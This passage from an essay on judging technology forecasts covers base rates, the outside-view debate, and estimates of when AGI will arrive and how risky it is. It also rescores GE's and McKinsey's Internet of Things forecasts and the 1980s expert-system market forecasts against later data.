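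Forecasters also need to know how confident past forecasters were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concluded that they expected about that share to come true. His evidence was their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would have accepted odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. Odds of 5 to 1 mean a probability of 83%, so they must have given the innovations on the main list a higher probability than that.

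If they gave every item a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was (0.90 − 0.45)² + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each item 50%. Muehlhauser warned that many of the forecasts were ambiguous, that the judges often disagreed, and that nobody had asked other experts in 1967 for a comparison. Still, getting 45 of 100 bold claims about the next 33 years right would have been respectable if they had given each a 45% chance, so their main fault was overconfidence.

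Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. That is a reason not to automatically push back every forecast date for AI, although the Deep Shift respondents did err heavily towards early dates.

### Whether computing is easier to forecast

Albright sorted the forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields. About 80% of those for computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or fewer in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for physical ones, such as weapons and vehicles. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0044, or 0.035 on a stricter count of correct forecasts). Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but couldn't explain why from their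 data.

Computing forecasts may have a good record because the cost of computing fell along a steady trend that was already visible in 1967, as Albright suggested. The economist John Kay's *the future is not what it used to be* (1998) points to another possible reason. Kay argued that someone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicine would have expected far more than happened, and that electronics was the only area where the projection would have been too low. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 can't fail by being too cautious, so it will tend to succeed in whichever field moves fastest, even if the forecaster had no idea how far that field would go. The good record in computing is therefore consistent with forecasters having underestimated computers.

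Speed helps much less with claims about use and money. Nearly everything on the Deep Shift list was digital, and none of the amounts it predicted came true. Many of the picks Funk studied were also in computing or electronics, and most sold little. The medical experts of 2001 did very well without a trend like the one in computing chips.

If well-informed people already consider it very likely that an AI system will be able to do a certain thing by a certain date, a forecaster can reasonably start with a high probability, perhaps near 80%. Kahn and Wiener listed claims of this kind. The forecaster has much less reason to be confident that a tenth of firms will depend on the system by then.

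### The outside view and its critics

Judging a case by its reference class is often called taking the outside view, while the inside view starts from the details of the case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when people apply both with equal skill. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, defends the outside view by citing them and Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust.

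Much of the evidence for the outside view comes from repeated, similar events, such as how late people finish their Christmas shopping compared with earlier years. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that AI isn't like this, and he calls the outside view a "conversation-halter" because people invoke it to end an argument. Forecasters who argue online about AI call what happens next "reference class tennis", in which two people choose different reference classes and neither learns anything about AI. One person puts the arrival of powerful AI in the class of predictions of a radically different future, which usually fail. The other puts that scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will resemble the past, which have also failed.

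Defenders of the method have replied with examples of its long-range success. People have repeatedly predicted that shortages of coal or food would end economic growth, and a forecaster who had ignored the details and expected growth of 2 to 3% a year would have done better. Critics suspected that the defenders had picked those examples because they turned out well, and offered as counterexamples nuclear weapons, powered flight, the Moon landing and the internet, none of which had a precedent. The defenders answered that none of those inventions changed the long-run growth rate, but conceded that the industrial revolution was a harder case.

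The two sides were partly making different kinds of claims. The critics' examples show that unprecedented technologies do get built, and the defenders' examples show that these technologies usually don't change the rate of economic growth. Both can be true, in which case the industrial revolution is the most important comparison, because transformative AI is by definition a change on that scale.

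The phrase "outside view" causes some of the confusion. Forecasters have used it to mean extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or feeling that a claim sounds too strange. Some want to drop the phrase because only forecasting from a well-matched reference class has a good track record, and the other methods get undeserved credit from sharing its name. Opponents of dropping it prefer "an outside view" to "the outside view", to make clear that there is more than one. They also worry that without the phrase, people will stop looking for base rates and make worse forecasts by relying on vivid stories about the case at hand. Dropping the phrase might also change little, since people could use "reference class" to shut down arguments in the same way.

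The same debate produced a practical test. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the comparison is only an analogy, and the frequency in the class deserves less weight. The test has no sharp line, and even assuming that next year's Christmas shopping will be like the last ten years' is a judgement, but it helps separate claims about AI. An AI product for checking invoices fits among the business software on Gartner's charts. A machine that can do every job doesn't, because no technology on the charts could do the work of the people who make and sell all the others.

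Freitas-Groff accepts that people play "reference class tennis", each choosing the comparison that favors their view, but doesn't think this makes such comparisons useless. Some reference classes are more plausible than others, and using several shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

### Base rates people have already applied to AI

The Open Philanthropy researcher Tom Davidson tried to estimate when artificial general intelligence would arrive, using as little information about AI as possible. As Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* summarises the method, Davidson considered what someone would predict if they had gone into isolation when AI research began, in 1956 by default, and had learned each year only how much effort had gone into it and whether it had succeeded. As of 2021, Davidson's best guess for that person was an 8% chance of success by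 2036, within a range of 1 to 18%. His best guesses for later dates were 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

The method extends an old puzzle about the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. A simplified version for AI is:

P = n / (N + n + 1/f − 1)

Here N is the number of years of failure so far, n is the number of years ahead, and f is the chance one would have given to success in the very first year. With N = 65 and n = 15, for the period from 2021 to 2036, the answer depends heavily on f:

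| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of success by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 18.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.4% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% |

Nobody in 1956 could have measured f, so we have to choose it by judgement. Different choices give answers across nearly the whole of Davidson's range. The start date matters less than it might seem, because Davidson also measured effort in researchers and computing power. Even if humanity had been trying for 10,000 years, most of the researchers and nearly all the computing power would belong to recent decades.

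With f at 1 in 100, the calendar version gives an 8.4% chance of success by 2036 when calculated in 2021, and 5.6% when calculated at the end of 2026, because five more years have passed. The chance would have fallen by the same amount whether AI had stood still or made great progress. The calendar version is a reasonable reply to people who say that decades of failure rule out success soon, which is how Karnofsky uses it, but it is a poor final estimate for anyone who can see what the systems do. Karnofsky's own estimates in 2021 were higher, at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

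People also cite AI's own history as a reference class, because researchers have repeatedly promised thinking machines. Karnofsky draws on another Open Philanthropy report, which found that this history contains fewer cases than people suppose. Hopes for human-level AI ran highest from 1956 to 1973, and afterwards few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about useful, narrow expert systems. Counting both as failed forecasts of general AI mixes two kinds of claim. Separating them leaves about one wave of failed forecasts, which is too few for a base rate.

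Freitas-Groff used many more classes, for the risk that superhuman AI would drive humanity extinct or take control of most resources within fifty years. Four of them, with the lowest and highest estimates and a weighted average:

| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, more intelligent species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |
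| Past inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Past major inventions | Chance of transforming society | 1.3–17.8% | 13.7% |

Combining the classes in different ways gave estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The disagreement is over which class AI belongs to. Someone who thinks of AI as a new species will worry far more than someone who thinks of it as another natural hazard.

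The estimate in the row on threatening inventions is less empirical than it looks, because no invention has ever wiped out humanity. It comes from a formula that starts with half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary harmless invention, and gives 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless inventions. A list of about 80 inventions produces 0.6%, and a list of seven produces about 6%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the length of the list, and Freitas-Groff says that the extinction figures depend heavily on the starting assumption.

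The row on major inventions is the closest match for a claim that AI will transform society, although it relies on one person's view of which inventions were major and which were transformative. It estimates how often a major invention transforms society, whereas Davidson estimated how likely it is that someone will build general AI. Multiplying his 20% for 2100 by 13.7% gives just under 3%, but that product is right only if general AI would be a typical major invention. Someone who thinks a machine able to do almost any job would transform society almost by definition should stay close to 20%.

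## The industrial internet and the Internet of Things, scored

GE and the consultancy McKinsey both tried to estimate the value of connecting machines to the internet. GE started from the whole economy and asked how much faster productivity might grow. McKinsey added up the value of more than a hundred individual uses, such as a sensor that warns when a pump is about to fail. GE's method produced a claim that anyone can check against national statistics. McKinsey's total doesn't correspond to any figure in the national accounts, but the firm reassessed it after six years.

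*The Internet of Things* (Chui, Collins and Patel, 2021), McKinsey's rescoring, defines the Internet of Things as sensors and actuators (parts that move or switch something) linked by networks to computers. The definition excludes smartphones and personal computers, which mainly take input from a person. GE's industrial internet is roughly the part of the Internet of Things found in industry and hospitals.

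### How GE reached $15 trillion

GE's forecast of November 2012 has four steps:

1. The industrial internet adds 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of US labour productivity, which is output per hour worked.
2. After twenty years, average American incomes are higher by 25 to 40% of their 2012 level than they would otherwise have been.
3. The rest of the world achieves half of the American productivity gain.
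4. World GDP is then $10 trillion to $15 trillion higher.

The whole estimate depends on the first step, and GE based that number on the first internet boom rather than on anything its machines did. Annunziata, the report's co-author, explained the reasoning in a column for the economics site VoxEU. US productivity grew by 3.1% a year from 1996 to 2004, during the boom, and by 1.6% a year after 2005. Annunziata thought it "not unreasonable to posit" that the industrial internet might have a comparable effect, which would return growth to its earlier peak. The upper figure of 1.5 points is the gap between the two growth rates. In the same paragraph, Annunziata called forecasting productivity an extremely difficult exercise.

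Even if accurate, GE's examples from single industries don't support its headline claim of trillions. GE's *A European Perspective* (2013) lists what a 1% improvement would save: $30 billion in aviation fuel, $66 billion in fuel for gas-fired power plants, $63 billion in health care, $27 billion in rail freight and $90 billion in oil and gas investment. These add up to $276 billion, or about $18 billion a year if each figure covers fifteen years, as the aviation figure does. Even if every figure were annual, the total would be less than 3% of $10 trillion.

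The compounding in the second step is sound, but easy to misread. An extra 1 point a year for twenty years makes incomes 22% higher than they would have been (1.01²⁰ = 1.22), and an extra 1.5 points makes them 35% higher. GE's percentages are larger because they express the gain as a share of 2012 incomes:

gain = (1 + g + x)²⁰ − (1 + g)²⁰

Here g is the yearly growth without the industrial internet and x is the extra growth. With g at 0.8%, the formula gives 26% and 40%, almost exactly GE's range. With g at 1.6%, the recent productivity trend that Annunziata quoted, it gives 30% and 47%.

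GE called the third step conservative, but its own account of the 1990s suggests it was optimistic. After 1995, American productivity growth doubled, while the European Union's fell from 2.4% to 1.5%. GE blamed low investment in computing and rigid labour and product markets. So in the one episode on which GE modelled its forecast, Europe got none of the American gain, let alone half. GE took this as a warning that Europe needed reforms, but did not change its estimate.

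The European figure also leans high, for a different reason. GE put the gain for Europe at $2.8 trillion by 2030, assuming annual growth would be 0.75 percentage points higher, half the upper assumption for America. Its chart gives a "strong" and a "moderate" case for each country or region. The strong cases total $2.8 trillion and the moderate ones $1.7 trillion, so GE's headline figure is the strong case. GE then compared the $2.8 trillion with the size of the euro area's economy, although the chart also includes Britain and Russia.

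More than half of the world total depends on the assumption about other countries. GE described that total, $10 trillion to $15 trillion, as the size of the US economy at the time. If the US economy was worth $15 trillion, income gains of 25 to 40% would add about $4 trillion to $6 trillion. The other 60% or so of the world total would have to come from countries that GE had not studied closely.

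### Thirteen years of productivity growth

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports average productivity growth over whole business cycles, and no cycle began in 2012. According to its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity outside farming grew 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, and 2.2% a year from then to the end of 2025. Seven years at the first rate and six at the second give an average of about 1.8% a year from the end of 2012 to the end of 2025. That is probably a little high, because the first rate includes the jump in productivity in 2009 and 2010, as the economy came out of recession.

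| Case | Growth a year | Total rise, end of 2012 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The trend after 2005 continues | 1.6% | 23% |
| GE's lower figure | 2.6% | 40% |
| GE's upper figure | 3.1% | 49% |
| What happened, approximately | 1.8% | 26% |

Productivity growth has beaten the old trend by about 0.2 points a year, a fifth of GE's lower figure. GE's twenty-year forecast runs to late 2032, so it has not quite failed yet. To reach the lower figure by then, productivity would have to grow by about 4% a year for the seven years after 2025, which is faster than in the internet boom. It grew by 2.1% from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

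Annunziata had an explanation ready for slow results. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity surged about ten years later. On the same timetable, gains from the industrial internet might have arrived in the early 2020s, and overall productivity did speed up after 2019. But the gains should have appeared in industry first, since GE wrote in 2013 that the revolution "starts with the machines" and that services would benefit later. Manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.1% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 0.4% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with an average of 2.1% a year since 1987. It grew by 2.0% in 2025, its best year since 2010 but still slightly below that average.

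This comparison shows that the predicted acceleration didn't come, but not what the technology contributed, since productivity might have grown even more slowly without it. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because GE wrote only that the industrial internet "could" raise incomes if it raised productivity by a certain amount. A testable version would be: "US nonfarm labour productivity grows by at least 2.6% a year from the fourth quarter of 2012 to the fourth quarter of 2032, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics." Even this version doesn't specify the cause, so an AI boom in the next few years could make it true even if industrial sensors contributed little.

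### GE's own bet

Jeff Immelt, GE's chief executive, backed the company's forecast by committing $1 billion to the technology. By October 2013 GE was promoting a range of products, including Taleris, a joint venture with the consultancy Accenture that helped airlines predict disruptions and recover from them. The centrepiece was Predix, a software platform for collecting and analysing data from industrial machines, including those GE had not built. *GE's Industrial Internet of Things Journey* (Resnick, 2016) described the company as having "a singular focus" on the industrial internet.

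GE set a target of $15 billion in software revenue for 2020. In 2017, the year Immelt left, it cut the target to $12 billion. At the end of 2018 it announced it would move much of its software business into a separate company with about $1.2 billion a year in software revenue. That is a tenth of the reduced target, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the target covered digital sales across all of GE's divisions. GE has since split into three companies, for aerospace, energy and health care.

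Predix is weaker evidence against the industrial internet than it looks. GE had made two separate bets, that connected machines would raise productivity and that customers would buy the software from GE. The second could fail while the first succeeded, if airlines and factories bought from someone else or built their own systems. Chui and colleagues describe a market of proprietary systems that don't work together, and estimate that 25% to 74% of the potential value for 2030 depends on those systems working together. One manufacturer's platform struggles in such a market because rival manufacturers have to open their machines to it. The productivity figures are better evidence on the first bet, since they count gains from every supplier's products.

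### McKinsey's sum of uses

McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, estimated in 2015 that the Internet of Things could be worth $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year by 2025. It divided the world into nine settings, such as factories, homes and cities, listed the uses in each, and multiplied three numbers for every use:

value = scale × impact × adoption

Scale is the amount of money or activity the use could affect. Impact is the share of that amount the use would save or add. Adoption is the fraction of potential users who have deployed it at full scale, so a company running a trial counts as zero. McKinsey then added up the results.

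As an invented example, suppose that factories spend $500 billion a year on maintenance, that sensors cut this cost by 20% where they are used, and that 30% of factories use them. The sensors save $30 billion a year. If only 10% of factories adopt them, they save $10 billion, even though they work as well as expected.

Multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors. If scale, impact and adoption are each 25% too high, the resulting value is almost twice what it should be (1.25³ = 1.95). Adding up many uses reduces the error only if the individual errors point in different directions, and experts who are excited about a technology may overestimate adoption for every use. The total also depends heavily on a few uses. McKinsey sorted the uses into 99 combinations of setting and purpose, and five of these made up about half of the potential value in 2020. An error about factory operations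 can therefore affect the total more than accurate estimates of a dozen smaller uses.

The result is a potential value. Chui and colleagues list what it leaves out:

- It is not a forecast of GDP or of the revenue of companies that sell the technology. It includes benefits to consumers that GDP doesn't count.
- They have not adjusted it for risk or probability.
- The individual estimates "are not additive", because uses overlap and some of the same value appears under more than one of them.

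The last warning is in tension with the headline total for 2030, which is the sum of the estimates for the nine settings. The low ends add up to $5.5 trillion and the high ends to $12.5 trillion, compared with a published range of $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion. If the settings overlap a lot, the totals are too high even if the estimate for each setting is right.

The method is still useful because forecasters have to write down an adoption rate for each use, and others can later check which rates were wrong. GE's analogy with the 1990s has no such rates to check. McKinsey has since applied a similar method to generative AI, adding up individual uses.

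### The 2021 rescoring

Six years later, Chui and colleagues repeated the exercise with the same method and newer inputs. They cut the estimate for 2025 to between $2.8 trillion and $6.3 trillion, 28% lower at the bottom of the range and 44% lower at the top. The figures in the table are in billions of dollars a year.

| Setting | Estimate for 2025, made in 2015 | Estimate for 2025, made in 2021 | Change at the top |
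|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 1,200–3,700 | 690–1,750 | −53% |
| Cities | 930–1,700 | 470–840 | −50% |
| Human health | 170–1,590 | 350–780 | −51% |
| Retail | 420–1,200 | 310–610 | −49% |
| Work sites, such as mines | 160–920 | 220–790 | −14% |
| Outside, such as shipping routes | 550–850 | 200–430 | −49% |
| Vehicles | 210–740 | 210–340 | −54% |
| Homes | 200–350 | 280–520 | +50% |
| Offices | 60–140 | 90–230 | +56% |
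| Total | 3,900–11,100 | 2,800–6,300 | −44% |

Factories account for about 40% of the fall at the top of the range. Offices had the largest percentage rise, but from a small base, and McKinsey cut its estimate of what offices had gained by 2020. Homes are the only setting where the estimates for both 2020 and 2025 rose.

Slower adoption explains 75% of the drop in the upper total, and smaller effects from each use explain the other 25%. Changes in scale, such as oil prices, mattered little. Chui and colleagues concluded that the technology was generally good enough and that customers saw value in it. But some 70% of manufacturers had been unable to move beyond trials, which McKinsey calls "pilot purgatory". The reasons included cost, security, installation, and managers who treated the change as an IT project when it meant reorganising how people worked.

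By contrast, the share of households in developed countries using gadgets that automate chores, mainly robot vacuum cleaners, rose from 3% to 10%. A household can start using a robot vacuum the day it buys one, whereas a factory must first retrain workers or connect a new control system to machines that may be thirty years old.

Slow organisations don't fully explain the error in McKinsey's forecast for vehicles. Driverless cars were harder to build than McKinsey expected, as well as harder to get past regulators, so the forecast was wrong about the technology too.

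The 2015 forecast is hard to prove wrong because its range ran from $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion, with no probability attached. If the true figure for 2025 was $4 trillion, the forecast was right, but anyone who had planned for the middle of the range would have expected nearly twice as much. The revised figures for 2025 were also a forecast, made four years ahead by asking experts, so they show how far McKinsey's own view had moved, not what the Internet of Things was worth in 2025.

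In May 2013, McKinsey had estimated the technology's value at $2.7 trillion to $6.2 trillion by 2025. It raised this to as much as $11.1 trillion in 2015, then lowered it in 2021 almost to the 2013 estimate. The match may be partly luck, since the estimates may not cover the same uses. A reader in 2015 could have taken the increase as a sign that the technology was doing better than expected, but the 2013 estimate would have been the better forecast.

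McKinsey also pushed back its forecast. Its new range for 2030 is $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion, a little above its old range for 2025. To reach that range from the 2020 estimates, the value would have to grow about 22% a year for a decade. McKinsey sells advice on the Internet of Things and had served more than 350 large clients on it, so it had some incentive to publish a large estimate. It deserves credit for reporting that its earlier forecast missed, which few forecasters do.

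### What had been "captured" by 2020

In the rescoring, Chui and colleagues also write that the Internet of Things had captured $1.6 trillion of value by the end of 2020, at the lower end of the range from their 2015 work. Readers will naturally take this to mean money already saved or earned.

But the detailed estimate for 2020 ranges from $740 billion to $1.6 trillion. That range comes from the same three-way multiplication, with experts judging adoption and impact. Elsewhere the same publication puts the value generated in 2020 at $1.3 trillion.

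The verdict depends on which figure is used. The 2015 scenarios implied $1.1 trillion to $3.6 trillion for 2020. The $1.6 trillion figure is about a fifth of the way up that range, which fits McKinsey's description. The middle of the newer range, about $1.2 trillion, is barely inside the 2015 range, and the bottom is a third below the lowest 2015 scenario. It would have been fairer to say that the value was at or below the low end of what McKinsey expected.

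### Fifty billion devices

Forecasts of connected devices should be easier to check than forecasts of trillions of dollars. Hans Vestberg, then chief executive of the telecoms equipment maker Ericsson, made the best-known one in 2010, when he predicted 50 billion devices by 2020. The network equipment maker Cisco repeated the forecast a year later. The research firm IoT Analytics estimated that there were 21.7 billion connected devices at the end of 2020. Of those, 10 billion were phones, computers and the like, and 11.7 billion were Internet of Things devices such as smart meters and connected cars.

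The forecast was therefore more than double the actual total if phones and computers count, and more than four times the total if they don't. IoT Analytics' total is also an estimate, but it would have to be very far off for the forecast to have been right.

A correct device count would have shown only that people had connected the devices, while their value depends on how people use the data. A factory that installs a thousand sensors for a trial and then ignores the readings adds a thousand to the device count but nothing to McKinsey's value total, where adoption means use at full scale. Device and value forecasts for the same technology should be separate component claims, and the device forecast should usually get the higher probability.

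### Stacked estimates

In March 2014, AT&T, Cisco, GE, IBM and Intel founded the Industrial Internet Consortium to speed up adoption. The consortium's *Introductory White Paper* cites three estimates in one paragraph. McKinsey estimated an annual economic impact of $2.7 trillion to $6.2 trillion by 2025. Gartner predicted that smart machines would replace one in three knowledge workers by 2020. GE estimated a gain of $10 trillion to $15 trillion in world GDP over twenty years.

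Set side by side, they look like three firms arriving at the same conclusion. They measure different things:

| Source | What the figure measures | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Potential value, including benefits that GDP leaves out | 2025 | The assumed rates of adoption |
| Gartner | Jobs that machines take over | 2020 | None stated |
| GE | Extra GDP | About 2032 | An American productivity boom, and half as much elsewhere |

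None of the three can confirm another. McKinsey's figure could be correct even if GDP did not visibly change, and GE's could be correct even if every knowledge worker kept their job. They also share assumptions, above all that companies would adopt the technology quickly, so the slow adoption that McKinsey later found weakens all three.

The sources weren't independent of the consortium either. GE and Cisco were both founders, and Cisco supplied the claim that 99% of things were still unconnected. The figure makes the untapped market look enormous, but it depends on what counts as a "thing", which the consortium didn't define.

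People tend to drop the conditions on an estimate when they repeat it. The consortium repeats GE's estimate without the assumption that other countries would achieve half of the American gain, and McKinsey's range without saying that it was a potential value. Later in the paper, the consortium writes that the economic impact "will be enormous". Citing the accounting firm PwC, it also writes that the industrial internet could cut annual health care costs by roughly 25%, or about $100 billion. But $100 billion is 25% of $400 billion, and Americans alone spent more than $2 trillion on health care in 2010, so the 25% must refer to a part of the spending that the consortium doesn't name.

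Gartner's claim was the boldest of the three and had the earliest deadline. Machines did not replace a third of knowledge workers by 2020. In the United States, more people held managerial and professional jobs in 2019 than in 2013. The claim had little to do with sensors in jet engines. The consortium linked it to the industrial internet in a single sentence, claiming that "this convergence" of machines and data leads to the smart machines that take the jobs. Checking only whether factories had connected their equipment would not have tested the claim.

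## Expert systems, scored

Gartner's claim that machines would replace knowledge workers had a precedent. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, hoping to put a specialist's judgement into a computer where other staff could use it. Expert systems were the only form of AI among the four bundles, and researchers later investigated what had become of individual systems.

### How the programs worked

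An expert system consists of a set of if-then rules and a program, the inference engine, that applies them to the facts of a case. A "knowledge engineer" writes the rules after interviewing specialists about how they make decisions. When the facts meet a rule's conditions, the engine adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, which may then meet the conditions of another rule.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used an expert system named XCON to check and complete orders for its VAX computers, each of which had about 90 components. Three invented rules, far simpler than XCON's own, show how the chaining works:

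1. If an order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If the controller has no free slot to plug into, add a board with more slots.
3. If the cabinet has no room for another board, add a second cabinet.

An order for one disk drive can therefore end with a second cabinet, although no rule mentions both.

DEC had already tried and failed three times to automate this job with conventional software. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) blame the failures partly on programming methods that kept the knowledge implicit, which made the programs hard to understand and change. In 1978 DEC tried again with John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University. Their 1980 prototype had about 750 rules. After more than 50 person-years of further work, XCON had about 3,500 rules and configured over 97% of VAX orders. It saved DEC $25 million a year, according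 to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*.

The team added roughly 2,500 rules to XCON, all written by hand. About half refined knowledge the system was already supposed to contain. Another 35% covered new types of computer, and 15% added tasks such as planning where the racks would stand. Upkeep stayed expensive, though Bobrow and colleagues thought the savings easily justified it.

### What the bundle contained

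Some suppliers sold finished expert systems, but the faster-growing product was the shell, an expert system without rules, to which customers added their own. Many of the most powerful shells ran on Lisp machines, workstations built for the programming language AI researchers favoured. Symbolics, the biggest company in the business, had sales of $69 million in its 1985 fiscal year, about 30% of them to the Defense Department and NASA, according to the Associated Press' *A Reasonable Expectation* (1986).

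Japan's government created the sense of urgency with its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and aimed to build a new kind of computer around logical inference. The promise about office work came from vendors and their customers. Palladian Software sold a $95,000 program, Financial Advisor, that assessed business plans, and a planning director at the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand told the Associated Press, "I think it could replace an MBA." But Palladian's chairman told the same reporter that the program could not make the decision and would not replace people.

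These parts reinforced each other. The research firm INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) listed the Japanese project first among its reasons to expect growth. But Japan's planners had openly drawn on Western research, as d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins point out in *Expert systems in UK business*. American companies were partly taking encouragement from their own ideas, so Japan's confidence was weak evidence that the ideas would work.

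The parts also failed separately. An expert-system shell could cost $80,000 and a single-user workstation another $30,000, and most companies preferred to use computers they already owned. Even DEC had rewritten the language underlying XCON because the Lisp version was too slow for daily use. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, according to *AI winter*. Japan spent about $400 million on the Fifth Generation project, which missed most of its ambitious goals, according to eCampusOntario's *AI Evolution*.

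Meanwhile, *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990), from Paul Harmon's newsletter, reported that corporate users were growing more confident and concluded that software for mainframes had won. Betting on mainframes went wrong too. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* attributed much of the vendors' losses from 1989 to 1992 to the collapse of the mainframe business. An investor could have been right that companies would use expert systems and still have lost money twice by choosing the wrong machines.

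### The market forecasts

Research firms published numerical forecasts of the boom. Laws (1983), in *IRD Report*, passed on a forecast by International Resource Development (IRD), and the Associated Press reported one by the consultancy Arthur D. Little. In *Expert systems*, Johnson, Hewett and colleagues (1988) at the consultancy Ovum predicted a "second wave" after the losses of 1987 and 1988.

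The Commerce Department's assessment gives the outcomes for the early 1990s. The nearest check for 2005 is the research firm BCC's estimate of $11.9 billion in 2002, growing by 12.2% a year, cited in KMWorld's *Artificial intelligence past and future*.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| IRD, 1983 | $8 billion for all AI hardware, software and services in 1993 | About $900 million worldwide in 1993 |
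| INPUT, 1985 | $885 million for AI software and services in 1990 | About $900 million worldwide in 1993, $600 million of it in North America |
| Arthur D. Little, by 1986 | $126 billion for "thinking" computers in 2005 | About $17 billion, from BCC's figures |
| Ovum, 1988 | Growth of over 30% a year well into the 1990s | US vendors' revenue more than doubled from 1988 to 1993 |

IRD's forecast was too high by a factor of about nine. It counted hardware, which the Commerce Department's figure may leave out, but hardware sales would have had to reach $7 billion to close the gap. The error looks smaller as an annual growth rate. IRD started from $70 million in 1983, so it was forecasting growth of (8,000/70)^(1/10) − 1, or 61% a year. Actual growth was (900/70)^(1/10) − 1, or 29% a year. That is a success by most standards, but the difference between the two rates compounded over ten years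 into the ninefold error.

Arthur D. Little's forecast was about seven times too high, although BCC's definition of AI was broad and included decision-support software. Arthur D. Little also had a centre that built AI systems for clients, so it stood to gain from the enthusiasm. Ovum's error was smaller. Revenue that doubles in five years grows by 15% a year, and even tripling in that time would take growth of only 25% a year.

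INPUT came closest, since on the kindest reading its market arrived three years late. Its forecast covered five years, not ten or twenty. In the same year it published a much gloomier report for prospective buyers, *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985). The report for vendors had a chapter headed "AI Market Exploding", while the report for buyers found few practical applications and warned that the systems "may not work, and you may not know it". The buyers' report also predicted, ten years before Gartner's curve, that AI would follow what INPUT called the Lovelace cycle, in which people first overrate a new technology and then undervalue it.

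Harmon's newsletter graded its own forecasts for 1989. It had made eleven general predictions, such as that object-oriented programming would be the hottest topic of the year, and counted eight right, one mostly right and two wrong. It had also forecast unit sales for five kinds of shell. Four of those forecasts were too high:

| Kind of shell | Units forecast for 1989 | Units sold |
|---|---|---|
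| Mid-sized | 7,000 | About 4,500 |
| Mainframe | 400 | About 237 |
| Lisp-based | 1,100 | About 970 |
| Small, for personal computers | 70,000 | Fewer |
| Specialised by task | 200 | Over 200 |

Harmon's team had good industry contacts and was forecasting only a year ahead. It understood the trends well but still overestimated how much customers would buy.

### What became of the systems

The best evidence on use comes from T. Grandon Gill's *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (MIS Quarterly, 1995). Gill, an information-systems researcher, started from a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems and traced an important subset of them by telephone. By 1992 about a third were still thriving. Companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse.

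Gill found that most of the short-lived systems had not failed on technical performance or on cost. The most important causes were managerial:

- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had built it.
- The project stalled in the move from development to maintenance.
- The organisation's priorities changed.

A working expert system can be abandoned because of the reorganisation it would require. *Conducting Feasibility Studies for Knowledge Based Systems* (2018) describes a bank that built and successfully demonstrated an expert system for mortgage decisions, then realised that it would be most useful to branch staff. Giving it to them would have meant moving mortgage processing out of six regional centres and redeploying many of the people there, so the bank quietly shelved the system.

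Other cases are harder to classify. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, followed eight systems that their own group at Nokia had developed between 1986 and 1990. One, RFT, held design rules for radio circuits. The team found a prototype easy to build, but struggled to update the rules. Gill's categories would make this maintenance problem managerial, but it arose because someone had to revise hand-written rules whenever the engineering changed. Losing a developer also does more damage when no one else understands how thousands of rules interact. Gill's finding that the causes were mainly managerial is probably right about what companies reported, but it may understate how much the technology contributed.

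The figure of a third needs two other qualifications. The catalogue listed commercial applications, so it probably left out most projects that never got beyond a prototype. If only half of all projects reached use, for example, a third of those would be a sixth of the total. But companies also retire ordinary software, and without knowing how much conventional software from 1987 was still in use in 1992, we can't tell how much of the loss was specific to expert systems.

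### The evidence for success

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in business use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours or less, and called them "indispensable tools". Its findings and Gill's can both be right, because the survey measured how many systems companies launched and Gill measured how long they lasted. Systems usually get into print when they are new, so the survey could still count one that its owner dropped two years later.

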